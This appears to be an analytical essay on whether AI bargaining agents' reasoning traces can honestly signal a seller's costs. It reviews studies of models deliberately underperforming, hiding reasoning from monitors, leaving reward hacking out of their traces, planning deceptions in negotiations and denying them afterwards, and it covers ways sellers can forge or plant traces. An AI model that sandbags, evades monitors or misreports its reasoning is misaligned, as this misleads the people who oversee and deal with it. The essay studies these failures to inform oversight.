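Suppose each run costs *c* and a low-cost seller's run succeeds with probability *s*. An honest high-cost seller needs one run, while a low-cost seller that keeps going until it succeeds needs 1/*s* runs on average and pays *c*/*s*. This makes the trace a costly signal. At a success rate of 5%, the low-cost seller pays 20 times as much as the honest seller on average, but at 60.9% it pays only about 1.6 times as much.

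As before, the types separate if the liar would have to pay at least 20 and the honest seller at most 15. At a success rate of 5%, any cost per run from 1 to 15 separates them. At 60.9%, the cost has to be between about 12.2 and 15. At 93%, it would have to be at least 18.6, which the honest seller wouldn't pay.

Suppose prices are in dollars and each run costs five cents. A low-cost seller with a 5% success rate would then spend $1 on average to gain $20. At GPT-5.4's rate of 0.3%, it would spend about $17, which is still worth it. Only scores near the bottom of the March study's range would make the attempt unprofitable, since at 0.1% the seller would spend $50.

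These calculations make several assumptions, and the results are sensitive to two of them.

The first assumption is that the runs are independent. A compliance rate of 60.9% could mean that Astra succeeds about 61% of the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on 61% of tasks and never on the rest. In the second case, running the agent again wouldn't help. If low-cost sellers differed in the same way, only 61% of them could fake a high-cost trace however often they tried, and the buyer should keep offering 85. With independent runs, a second attempt raises the share to 85%, and the buyer should stop offering 85. The published averages don't show which case is closer. The sellers in the example also have nearly the same task, so perhaps almost all of them would succeed, or almost none. The 93% in AISI's test is above the limit after a single run, so independence doesn't matter there.

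The second assumption, which is much harder to judge, is that a model fakes a cost as easily as it follows a rule about words or capital letters.

### Whether obeying a rule is like faking a cost

OpenAI acknowledged in March that CoT-Control tests only a narrow set of abilities and may overestimate or underestimate a model's control.

It may overestimate control, because a trace can obey a rule without fooling anyone. A trace about genetics that never uses the word "chromosome" is still obviously about genetics. Astra's description of a sunlit desk hides the answer, but no buyer would take it for the reasoning behind a price. A convincing false trace has to leave out the true cost of 30, build a believable case on a false cost of 70, and fit the offers the agent has made.

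On the other hand, many of the rules in CoT-Control are unnatural. A model that alternates capital letters has to depart from normal writing at every letter. Reasoning from a false cost of 70 produces ordinary text of a kind common in training data, and the arithmetic is the same as for the real cost of 30. The model also has little reason to mention the real cost in its trace, whereas it would normally use the word "chromosome" repeatedly when solving a genetics problem. So a model that fails to follow CoT-Control's rules might still be able to reason from a false cost.

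OpenAI tested Astra on something closer to deception about content. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to get some answers wrong on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model checked the traces for signs that the mistakes were deliberate. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the checking model caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

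This is like the seller's problem, because the trace has to give a believable reason for an answer the model chose for another reason. If 89% of low-cost sellers could do as well against a buyer, high-cost traces would be worthless even without repeated runs. But this result comes from only one set of questions, and multiple-choice questions need little written reasoning. Haggling over one price doesn't need much either.

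When OpenAI told Astra only that someone was monitoring its trace, the reader caught about as many deliberate mistakes as when OpenAI didn't mention monitoring. But when OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system, mentioning a monitor made Astra write much less, and some of its successful attacks came with no reasoning in the trace. A seller's agent that reacted like this would show the buyer little or no reasoning, and the buyer would have to decide what that meant.

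OpenAI stresses that most of its findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. 凤凰网科技 notes the same limit on AISI's results, which don't show how often models hide things in ordinary use. This limit is important for safety, where the worry is that a model might deceive its developer on its own initiative. It is much less important in bargaining, because the seller profits from the deception and writes the agent's instructions.

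An honest seller may not benefit from the same ability. OpenAI asked Astra to make its traces either more or less revealing while it worked on programming tasks that it couldn't complete without cheating. A monitor caught less of the cheating when Astra tried to reveal less, but didn't catch more when Astra tried to reveal more. If this holds for bargaining, a low-cost seller can benefit from telling its agent to reveal less, but a high-cost seller gains little from telling its agent to reveal more.

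The best remaining evidence for buyers comes from tasks that need a lot of written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while they worked on a programming job. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely on some problems it could usually solve openly. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw its trace and actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs inside text about something else.

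In another test, Astra had a secret task alongside its programming work, and it was more likely to mention that task in its trace when it reasoned for longer. Both results suggest that an agent would struggle to disguise a long plan, such as keeping up a pretense about a warranty for ten rounds.

The comparison with a negotiation is imperfect. The monitor was looking for mathematics unrelated to the programming job, which is easy to recognize. A negotiator's real and pretended plans are both about prices, warranties and delivery dates, so a buyer might read the real plan and mistake it for an option the negotiator considered and dropped.

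A rough calculation shows how much length could help the buyer if slips are recognizable. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each page without a slip, independently of the other pages. It then has about a 60% chance of completing 10 clean pages, 8% for 50 pages and 0.6% for 100 pages. For three in four low-cost sellers to have a clean trace to show, each would have to run its agent twice for a 10-page trace, 18 times for 50 pages and 234 times for 100 pages. The total each seller must generate therefore rises from 20 pages to 900 and then to 23,400.

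A longer trace helps protect the buyer when the agent has to think about its real aims on most of the pages, which is more likely in a contract with many issues than in the sale of one good. If the decision takes only one comparison, the agent can fill the other 99 pages of a 100-page trace with facts about the product, and it is unlikely to slip while doing so.

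## Whether the trace shown is the reasoning behind the offer

A seller whose agent can't write a convincing false trace has other ways to mislead the buyer. The seller can write the trace itself, show different text after the agent has set a price, or give the agent a false cost and show its real trace. A buyer relying on a trace therefore needs to know whether the stated model wrote it, whether the offer came from it, and whether the seller told the model the truth. Even if the model wrote the trace and the offer came from it, the trace can still be wrong about the cost.

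### What providers let a seller show

Sellers that use one of the leading closed models mostly can't show a raw trace, because they never receive one. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models they have to request it. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summarizing. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request.

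Users used to have wider access to full traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek showed users the full traces of its R1 model, and the feature was very popular. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, explains why OpenAI did not show full traces. The company feared that showing them would push it to clean them up in training, which would defeat the purpose of monitoring them. Uncleaned traces can also contain unsafe material, and competitors could train their own models on them (distillation).

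Even if the seller is honest, a summary may leave out something important. Asimov's Addendum points out that outsiders have no tools for checking how faithful a summary is to the original trace. Asking the agent to write its reasoning into its answer may not help, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests.

A seller that wants to show a raw trace can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But the seller then controls the computer, which makes these raw traces the easiest for it to tamper with. It can edit the trace, write the opening itself, or retrain the model.

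An independent party could read the raw trace for the buyer and report whether a summary had left out a lower price, while keeping the rest of the trace private. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, calls on developers to give third parties access to traces for safety monitoring, and to publish four indicators of how good the traces are and how well monitors can use them. It audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none publishes all four.

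### Proving which model wrote the text

Providers already sign traces for their own purposes. Anthropic attaches a signature to each block of Claude's thinking that contains an encrypted copy of the full text. When a customer sends the block back to continue a conversation, Anthropic uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it. For several recent models, Anthropic also checks that the customer hasn't changed the instructions or earlier messages. OpenAI removes encrypted reasoning that a customer moves to another organization, as a safeguard against distillation. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes reasoning if the customer has edited what came before it.

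A buyer can't rely on the signature to verify the trace a seller shows, because it authenticates the hidden trace and not necessarily the readable text beside it. If a customer requests a block with an empty text field and then fills in the field, Anthropic's system ignores the addition and recovers the original from the signature. A seller could therefore show a buyer an invented trace next to a genuine signature. The buyer often can't submit the block for checking either, because blocks from some of the newest models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it.

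Researchers have published methods that outsiders could use to check a trace. The most direct is to run the input and the finished trace through the model again and compare the model's internal numbers with a record from the original run. Generating a new trace and comparing the texts would be unreliable, because models choose their words partly at random, and tiny rounding differences between chips can change one word and then everything after it. It would also be much slower, since the model can process all the words of a finished text at once. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) shrank the record to 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes for a trace of 10,000 tokens. In its tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But the checker needs the model's weights and the whole input, so a buyer can't use the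 method on a closed model without the provider's help.

Trusted hardware avoids the second run. A chip runs the model in protected memory and signs a statement of which program it ran, using a key the manufacturer sealed inside it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that running models this way slowed most typical requests by less than 7%. The protection is weakest against the machine's owner. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from recent processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, which a seller running its own agent has.

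A cryptographic proof requires no trust in the hardware. It shows that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, without revealing the model's weights. The chance of forging one is negligible, but producing one takes a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters that took just under 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That delay might be acceptable for a supply contract, but for a sale that brings each side a gain of $15, and with a much larger model, the proof could cost more than the deal is worth.

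All three methods can show that a trace is genuine, but not how many other genuine traces the seller discarded. If a seller runs its agent 28 times and shows only the most convincing trace, the proof is still valid. A provider could certify the number of runs in one account, but the seller might have another account or use another provider.

### Whether a model can recognize its own trace

A buyer without a proof might try asking the seller's model whether the trace is its own. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested something close to this on four open-weight models. They altered half of the finished traces, then gave each model a trace as if the model had just written it and asked whether anyone had altered it. The traces were for problems in science, mathematics and general academic subjects.

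The models generally did only modestly better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. In many cases the difference was too small to rule out luck, even when the researchers had deleted the whole second half of the trace or replaced all of it with another model's work. The researchers had warned the models that changes were possible. In early tests without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

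The models also did no better with their own traces than with other models' traces. They could sometimes spot odd reasoning. When Napa and colleagues told them that someone had inserted an irrelevant step and asked them to find it, they succeeded between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. When someone had deleted or paraphrased a step, they found the place in only a few percent of cases. A seller's false trace would normally stay on topic, so a model would have little to notice.

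In the running example, the buyer should offer 85 only if such a test is right at least 57% of the time. This assumes that every low-cost seller shows a high-cost trace borrowed from another model, every high-cost seller shows its own, and the test recognizes both equally well. The chance that a passing trace is honest then equals the test's accuracy. Even at 60% accuracy, the buyer's average gain rises only from 17.5 to 18. A low-cost seller could also run the test itself and pick a trace that passes.

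The strongest closed models may do better, but their providers don't let outsiders insert text into a trace, so Napa and colleagues couldn't test them.

The result also suggests a way to cheat. With an open-weight model, a seller can write the first lines of the trace, such as "our cost is 70, so 65 would be a loss", and have the agent continue from there. The agent probably won't notice. The seller gains from this only if the planted words affect the offer.

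### Whether the offer depends on the text

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether text transplanted from another trace can redirect an agent's decision. Their agent, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step it wrote a trace and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers took the situation from one decision, attached the opening of a trace from another decision in which the agent had chosen a different move, and made the model choose immediately.

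The model mostly followed the transplanted trace. It gave the move from that trace an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had made in the actual situation only 13% to 17%. Adding a single sentence could also change the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues added one asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

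This is good evidence that a trace can affect a model's answer, at least in a simple task. But a trace that really does produce the offer can still mislead a buyer who takes that as a sign of honesty. If a negotiating agent behaves the same way, a low-cost seller can plant the opening of the trace, and the agent will ask for 85 because of it.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust the later part of a trace. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points and made it choose, to see when its preference stopped changing. This typically happened about halfway through the trace. In the decisions where the model also stated its choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. A passage near the end of a negotiator's trace that appears to weigh 65 against 85 may therefore come after the agent has settled on 85. The passage isn't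 necessarily false, since the agent could still have changed its mind while writing it. But the buyer can't tell from reading it whether the agent was still deciding or justifying a choice it had already made.

It is hard to measure how much a decision depends on the content of a trace, because editing the trace also disrupts its usual format. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a model that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting the model's trace short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from the disrupted format. After allowing for this, the paper found that the content of the trace had a modest but reliable influence.

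### How asking for reasoning changes the decision

Mendi and Bent also compared the model, Qwen3-8B, with and without a trace, using the same weights and instructions. They trained another version to decide directly.

| | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trace | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original model, with a trace | 23.2% | 57.9% |
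| Trained to decide directly, no trace | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained to decide directly, with a trace | 62.4% | 23.7% |

The original model spoke at almost every opportunity when it produced no reasoning trace. Producing one made it selective, but it then missed more than half of the moments when it was needed. "Exposing" reasoning here means making the model reason before it acts. Nobody tested whether the model behaves differently when a counterpart reads the trace.

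Accepting an offer or walking away is also a choice between acting and holding back, so an agent that reasons first might have a different walk-away point from one that answers directly. A buyer who insists on a trace could therefore change how the seller's agent bargains by making it reason first. If the seller turns reasoning off in the next round to save time, even a faithful trace from the previous round may be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

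The trained version made the best decisions, and it produced no reasoning trace. The reasoning version didn't catch up with further training, even when Mendi and Bent rewarded it for depending on its own reasoning. If the same is true of negotiation, an honest seller might prefer to let a direct model choose the offer and have another model write the explanation. The buyer would then receive a sensible explanation that had no part in the decision.

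This evidence comes mainly from a small model and artificial conversations. With larger models, researchers more often test whether the trace mentions what changed the answer.

### Whether the trace mentions what moved the offer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favored one answer or an answer key in the question's hidden data. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

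In a bargain, the true cost of 30 could act like the hint, shaping the agent's decisions without appearing in the trace. If low-cost sellers' agents mentioned the true cost as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints, 75% of their traces would be clean, which is also the highest share at which the buyer should still offer 85. If each of these sellers could run its agent a second time, about 94% would have a clean trace to show.

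The same study trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six versions of the tasks, it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its traces. A company that rewards its sales agent for high prices could likewise end up with traces that leave out the agent's tactics, even if the company isn't trying to hide them.

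Those models are now old. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested newer ones in a setting closer to a bargain. Each model had to earn credits to cover its running costs, and chose between packages that divided credits or tasks between itself and another model. In some versions, the researchers told the model that future partners would see its choices. In others, they said the other model spent its spare credits on video games. They measured how much each fact changed the model's choices, and how much of that change came from responses that gave the fact as a reason.

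GLM 5.3's full traces were available and usually included the reason, with some exceptions. For example, it treated the video-game player differently when dividing up tasks, but its trace didn't make clear why. Only summaries were available for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in several settings they understated the reason or almost left it out. Claude Fable 5.1's summaries were more informative in most settings but also missed some of the changes.

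The comparison can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol left the reason out of its trace or the summarizing model dropped it. Either way, the reason is missing from the summary, which is what a buyer would usually get. Perrault and Wilder advise researchers to study what models choose as well as what they write. A buyer that deals with the same agent repeatedly can do this too, by recording which offers the agent turns down.

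An explanation that the model writes afterwards can be even worse. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), four models played a restaurant consultant with a secret commission from an overpriced restaurant. In one condition, Pham told them to steer a tourist there and to lie if necessary. Their private plans nearly always included hiding this aim. After 30 games with a trusting tourist, Pham asked each model whether it had been trying to mislead the other player in any way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 said yes every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 97% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

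Claude's answer depended on the question. In games where the players could also see their past consultations, Pham asked whether Claude had thought of techniques to deceive the tourist for its own benefit, and Claude said yes every time. A seller that chooses the question can therefore get a denial from an agent that planned to deceive, without telling the agent to lie about its plan.

### When the seller misinforms its own agent

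A seller can still deceive the buyer by telling its own agent a false cost, even if the buyer has proof that the stated model wrote the trace and good evidence that the trace produced the offer. The trace is then genuine and faithful, but it starts from a false cost. The agent doesn't need to be able to shape its trace, so a model with no controllability would serve the seller as well as GPT-6 Astra.

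A proof of provenance has to cover the seller's private instructions as well as the model and the text. Otherwise the seller could tell its agent the true cost and add "reason as if it were 70", or paste in a finished trace for the agent to copy. In both cases, the model would still have written the text. Even a proof that covers the instructions doesn't rule out every kind of deception.

| What the seller does | Proof covers model and text | Proof also covers instructions |
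|---|---|---|
| Writes the trace itself | Caught | Caught |
| Tells the agent the cost is 30 and to argue from 70 | Not caught | Caught |
| Tells the agent the cost is 70 | Not caught | Not caught |

The last row is a problem because "Our cost is 70" looks the same in a high-cost seller's instructions as in a low-cost seller's. The proof establishes only that the agent read the number, which is still the seller's unsupported claim. Having the agent look up the cost in the company's database doesn't help, because the seller can change the database too. The buyer still needs evidence the seller couldn't have written, such as a supplier's invoice.

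Disclosing the instructions also burdens honest sellers, because the instructions may contain fallback positions on delivery or the names of other customers. A secure box like the one DiGiovanni and Clifton propose could reduce this burden by reporting only that the instructions contain a single cost and no guidance on how to present it. That would rule out the deception in the middle row of the table, but not the one in the last row.

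Misinforming an agent resembles an older bargaining tactic. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by handing a negotiation to an agent whose instructions are hard to change or whose incentives differ from their own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The tactic works if the other side can see that the agent won't give way.

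An agent that believes its cost is 70 won't accept 65, whatever the good really cost. If the buyer knows that the seller can't overrule the agent, it should offer 85 even if it is certain that the seller has lied, because it gains 15 by offering 85 and nothing by offering 65. Although the trace misstates the seller's cost, it accurately shows the worst deal the agent will accept. Every low-cost seller therefore has a reason to misinform its agent, and the buyer ends up with 15 from each deal, less than the 17.5 it averages without traces.

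If the seller can overrule its agent, the tactic no longer works, and the buyer can go back to offering 65. The buyer therefore needs to know who makes the final decision, and no record of what the model read and wrote can establish that.

The buyer may also do better if sellers know that its agent never reads traces or instructions and offers 65 to everyone. A low-cost seller that misinforms its agent and can't overrule it then loses a sale worth 35, so it does better to tell the agent the truth. The buyer's average returns to 17.5, but a seller whose cost really is 70 again makes no sale.

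## What experiments with AI negotiators show

Researchers have run many thousands of bargaining and similar games between AI agents, and several teams kept the agents' private reasoning. These records help show whether that reasoning contains useful information missing from the agents' messages, and what other agents do with information they read.

### Plans that differ from announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced to the group what it would do, and then acted. The researchers told the agents that nobody else would see the plan.

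One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but they would all do better if everyone ordered the cheap one. In groups of GPT-5.2 agents, 96.7% of orders differed from what the agent had announced. In more than 96% of those cases, the agent's private plan already named a different meal from its announcement, so someone who read the plans could have predicted most of these orders.

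A reader wouldn't have needed the plans for long, though, because listeners can soon assume the opposite of whatever an agent announces if it breaks its word almost every time. Plans would be more valuable when an agent breaks its word only sometimes, but in one such case they helped little. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT-5.2 broke about 29% of its announcements in this game, and its plans had predicted only 4.5% of those breaks. It may have decided after hearing whether the others would volunteer, which it couldn't have known when it wrote the plan. A seller's trace has the same weakness if the seller writes it before hearing the buyer's offer.

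The experiment also made it easy for agents to follow their plans. The researchers asked each agent what it meant to do and, separately, what it would announce, a hint that the answers might differ. They then showed the agent its plan again before it made its announcement and before it acted.

A plan to break an announcement is not always a plan to cheat, either. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Its groups averaged 2.99 points a round, while GPT-5.2's groups, in which nearly all players ordered the expensive meal, averaged 2.

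Agents can also break agreements without having planned to. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents share a pool of resources that each needed for its own projects. The agents exchanged messages and then chose their purchases at the same time. If they asked for more than the pool contained, both got nothing. In one game, an agent proposed taking eight units of wood and leaving two for its partner, and the partner agreed. The first agent then worked out its purchases from scratch in its private text, without mentioning the split it had proposed, and tried to buy all ten units, so both agents got nothing.

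If the partner had read the first agent's reasoning during the negotiation, it would have seen a sincere proposal, but it would still have lost the round by believing that proposal. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it labeled 17.1% of rounds as containing some kind of broken commitment. So even a trace that contains an honest plan is only moderately good evidence of what the agent will do later, especially if nothing reminds the agent of the plan.

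### Reading a car seller's reasoning

Private text can also contain facts that a seller is hiding. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one agent tried to sell another a used Nissan Altima with an asking price of $12,600. The seller had information that the transmission was failing and that a replacement would cost about $6,000, but its instructions were to keep this from the buyer. In some conditions, a small third model read the seller's reasoning along with each message and warned the buyer when the message concealed something important.

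In one example, the seller told the buyer that the car "runs perfectly", while writing in its reasoning that the shudder was temporarily masked and that no record mentioned it. When a mid-sized Qwen model negotiated to buy from a large one, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from about 8% to 41% with the monitor running. Average prices in the remaining deals also tended to fall, though many buyers paid well above a fair price. Despite the warnings, the smallest buyer model still bought the car more than half the time.

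Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the warnings by hand and judged 50 correct. They didn't measure how many deceptive messages the monitor missed. They also didn't test a monitor that read only the messages, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from access to the reasoning. Buyers might have walked away after any warning about the car.

A bigger gap is that no seller in the experiment had a sound car. All of them were instructed to hide a fault, so buyers were always right to be suspicious, and a monitor that sent a warning every time could have looked just as useful. In the running example, the buyer wants to tell a seller whose cost is 70 from one whose cost is 30. The equivalent experiment would include sellers with sound cars and measure how often buyers who had seen their reasoning believed them.

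### How honest agents are about their limits

The car sellers were told to hide something, but Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested how agents bargain when their instructions give them a role and a reservation price and leave the tactics to them. The agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. Sometimes only one side knew the other's reservation price.

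GPT-5.2 scored how truthfully the informed agents described their limits in the conversations. A score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 4 meant fully helpful even against the agent's interest. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. For example, a seller who would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice described $1.95 as a "fair price". A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in nearly the same order, though scores differed between judges.

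These agents sound like human hagglers, and buyers should treat their claims the way they would treat a person's. The models that played the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game also slanted the truth more than they hid it. But the scores are based on what agents told each other, so they don't show whether an agent would mislead as much in a trace it expected the other side to read.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for the money it made in these bargains. It got better deals and misled the other side more. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, the pair didn't learn to cooperate. Prices shifted in the seller's favor, and the total gains fell below those of the untrained model. The increase in misleading messages supports the earlier concern that rewarding a sales agent for high prices can produce misleading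 text nobody asked for, though the evidence comes from one small model's messages and not from its traces.

How often do agents pretend to be a different type? Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a buyer who privately knows whether demand for its product is high or low, and a seller who doesn't. A high-demand buyer can gain by passing for a low-demand one, much as a seller with a cost of 30 can gain by passing for one with a cost of 70. A language model inferred which strategies the buyers were using:

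| Average rate per negotiation | Low-demand buyers | High-demand buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Signaling their own type | 64.7% | 21.9% |
| Mimicking the other type | 1.3% | 13.8% |

The pattern makes sense because only low-demand buyers want the seller to know their type. If 13.8% of low-cost sellers faked a high-cost trace, the buyer in the running example could safely believe such traces, since the limit on such faking is 75%. But the rates are averages per negotiation, not the share of high-demand buyers who ever tried to mimic low-demand ones. They also depend on how another model interpreted each buyer's strategy. More capable models mimicked more often, so the rate may rise as companies upgrade their agents.

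A weak agent's trace can state its reservation value correctly and still be wrong about the worst deal the agent will accept. In the same study, Liang and Xu told agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract anyway. The figure was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the strongest.

A buyer also can't rely on a model's reputation from one kind of bargain when judging its announcements in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement it made in one of Shi and colleagues' games but broke 61.9% of its announcements in another, even though both games had the same three steps and the same kind of instructions.

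### How readily agents believe what they read

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also scored how trusting the uninformed agents were, from 0 (ignoring all the other side's claims) to 4 (trusting them completely). The averages ranged from about 2.3 to 2.7, between evaluating claims critically and tending to accept them. When neither side knew the other's limit, the averages fell to between about 1.4 and 2.1. These agents would therefore treat a seller's bluff about a cost of 70 with some skepticism, but they would not follow the cheap-talk advice to dismiss every unsupported claim.

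The averages understate how much differences between models matter. Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent in a group with four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma. The Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, while Llama trusted them and ordered the cheap one. Llama averaged 0.02 points a round, and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama averaged 0.82 and the GPT-5.2 agents 2.37. Llama didn't learn to distrust the others over ten rounds. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements, so more text from the other side can mean a bigger loss for an agent that takes claims at face value. In that position it averaged −0.10 with Claude and 0.23 with GPT-5.2.

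Those announcements were short, but Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, tested whether whole reasoning traces can mislead a reader. Four models each solved a set of problems, then rewrote their own correct reasoning to include one subtle but fatal error, keeping the same length and tone. Seven other models were then given the flawed trace for each problem they had already solved correctly on their own, and answered the problem again.

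The flawed traces turned 49% of the reader models' correct answers into wrong ones on school arithmetic, and between 28% and 40% on three other sets of questions. Larger reader models weren't reliably less affected. On arithmetic, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, lost 27% of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, lost 36%.

Which model sent the trace mattered more than which model read it. Traces from Phi-4-Reasoning overturned 77% of correct arithmetic answers, while traces from DeepSeek-R1 overturned 15%, largely because DeepSeek-R1 often refused to write false reasoning and sent a correct trace instead. A buyer can't rely on a seller's agent to refuse in the same way, because the seller can switch to a model that will write false reasoning.

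These readers had more reason to follow the trace than a buyer would. Their instructions asked for the answer "using the logic provided", so some of the errors reflect obedience more than trust, much as the risk manager in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment was following a rule when it rejected proposals without claims. Nobody told the readers that the sender might gain from misleading them, which a buyer would know. About a quarter of the flawed traces in a checked sample were also incoherent, and may have confused the readers instead of persuading them.

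In another respect, the buyer is worse off than these readers, because it can't work out the seller's cost for itself. A reader can check an arithmetic trace by redoing the sum, and all of these readers had already got the answer right once. The buyer can check that 41, 19 and 10 add up to 70, but not whether the seller really paid 41 for parts. If a model often abandons an answer it could have checked, it may not be much more careful with a number it can't check.

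### What agents do with information they believe

A buyer's agent that rightly believes a trace must still use what it learns to get a better deal, and agents are often bad at this.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, color, warranty and delivery. In some negotiations, they gave one or both agents an accurate ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents understood the list, and described the other side's wishes early and mostly correctly in their private reasoning. But informing the seller mainly helped the buyer. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible outcome), the buyer's average rose from 0.650 to 0.719, and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. Judging by the standard errors, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's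 gain probably isn't.

The informed sellers used what they knew to accommodate the buyer, often without asking for anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making agents write down before each offer what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. The plans looked sensible, but the deals were no more efficient, and when each side had the other's list, failures to agree rose from 13% to 20%.

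This limits what anyone can learn from a trace about an agent's aims. A trace may correctly state what the agent wants and what it thinks the other side wants, even if neither has much influence on its offers. In these negotiations, the first price either side mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the buyer or seller cared about price. A buyer might therefore gain more from opening with a low offer than from studying the seller's reasoning.

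Knowing the other side's limit didn't help much either. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, the agent that knew both reservation prices usually got less than half of the gains. Uninformed buyers captured between 58% and 70%, and uninformed sellers between 62% and 68%. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed agent will do better. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices, about two-thirds of which were beyond the other side's limit, while the informed agents opened more moderately and conceded more. If other agents behave like this, a buyer's agent that learns the seller's true cost from a trace may bargain less hard than one that has to guess.

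However, the effect of information depends on the model. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models in three kinds of market and varied how much each agent knew about the others. In one market, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single good, with the same model on both sides. The researchers scored each negotiation 1 for an even split of the gains, 0 for no deal, and something in between for an uneven split.

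| Model | Agents know only whether a worthwhile deal exists | Agents know both limits exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

An average of 0.17 is very low. A pair would get that score by splitting the gains about 96 to 4 every time, or by splitting them evenly in 17% of negotiations and failing to agree in the rest.

A pair of GPT-6 Sol agents comes fairly close to the even split assumed in the running example, where a seller with a cost of 70 makes a profit of 15. With Grok 4.7, a seller who gets the smaller share of a 96 to 4 split would make a little over 1. So before showing an honest trace, a seller has to consider which model will read it as well as whether that model will treat it as true.

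Exact information also caused problems in auctions with several buyers and sellers. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew everyone's limits, they demanded better prices and missed many worthwhile trades, and their gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. In all of these markets, the researchers put the true values in the agents' instructions. The agents had no reason to doubt these values, so the losses came from how the agents used the information.

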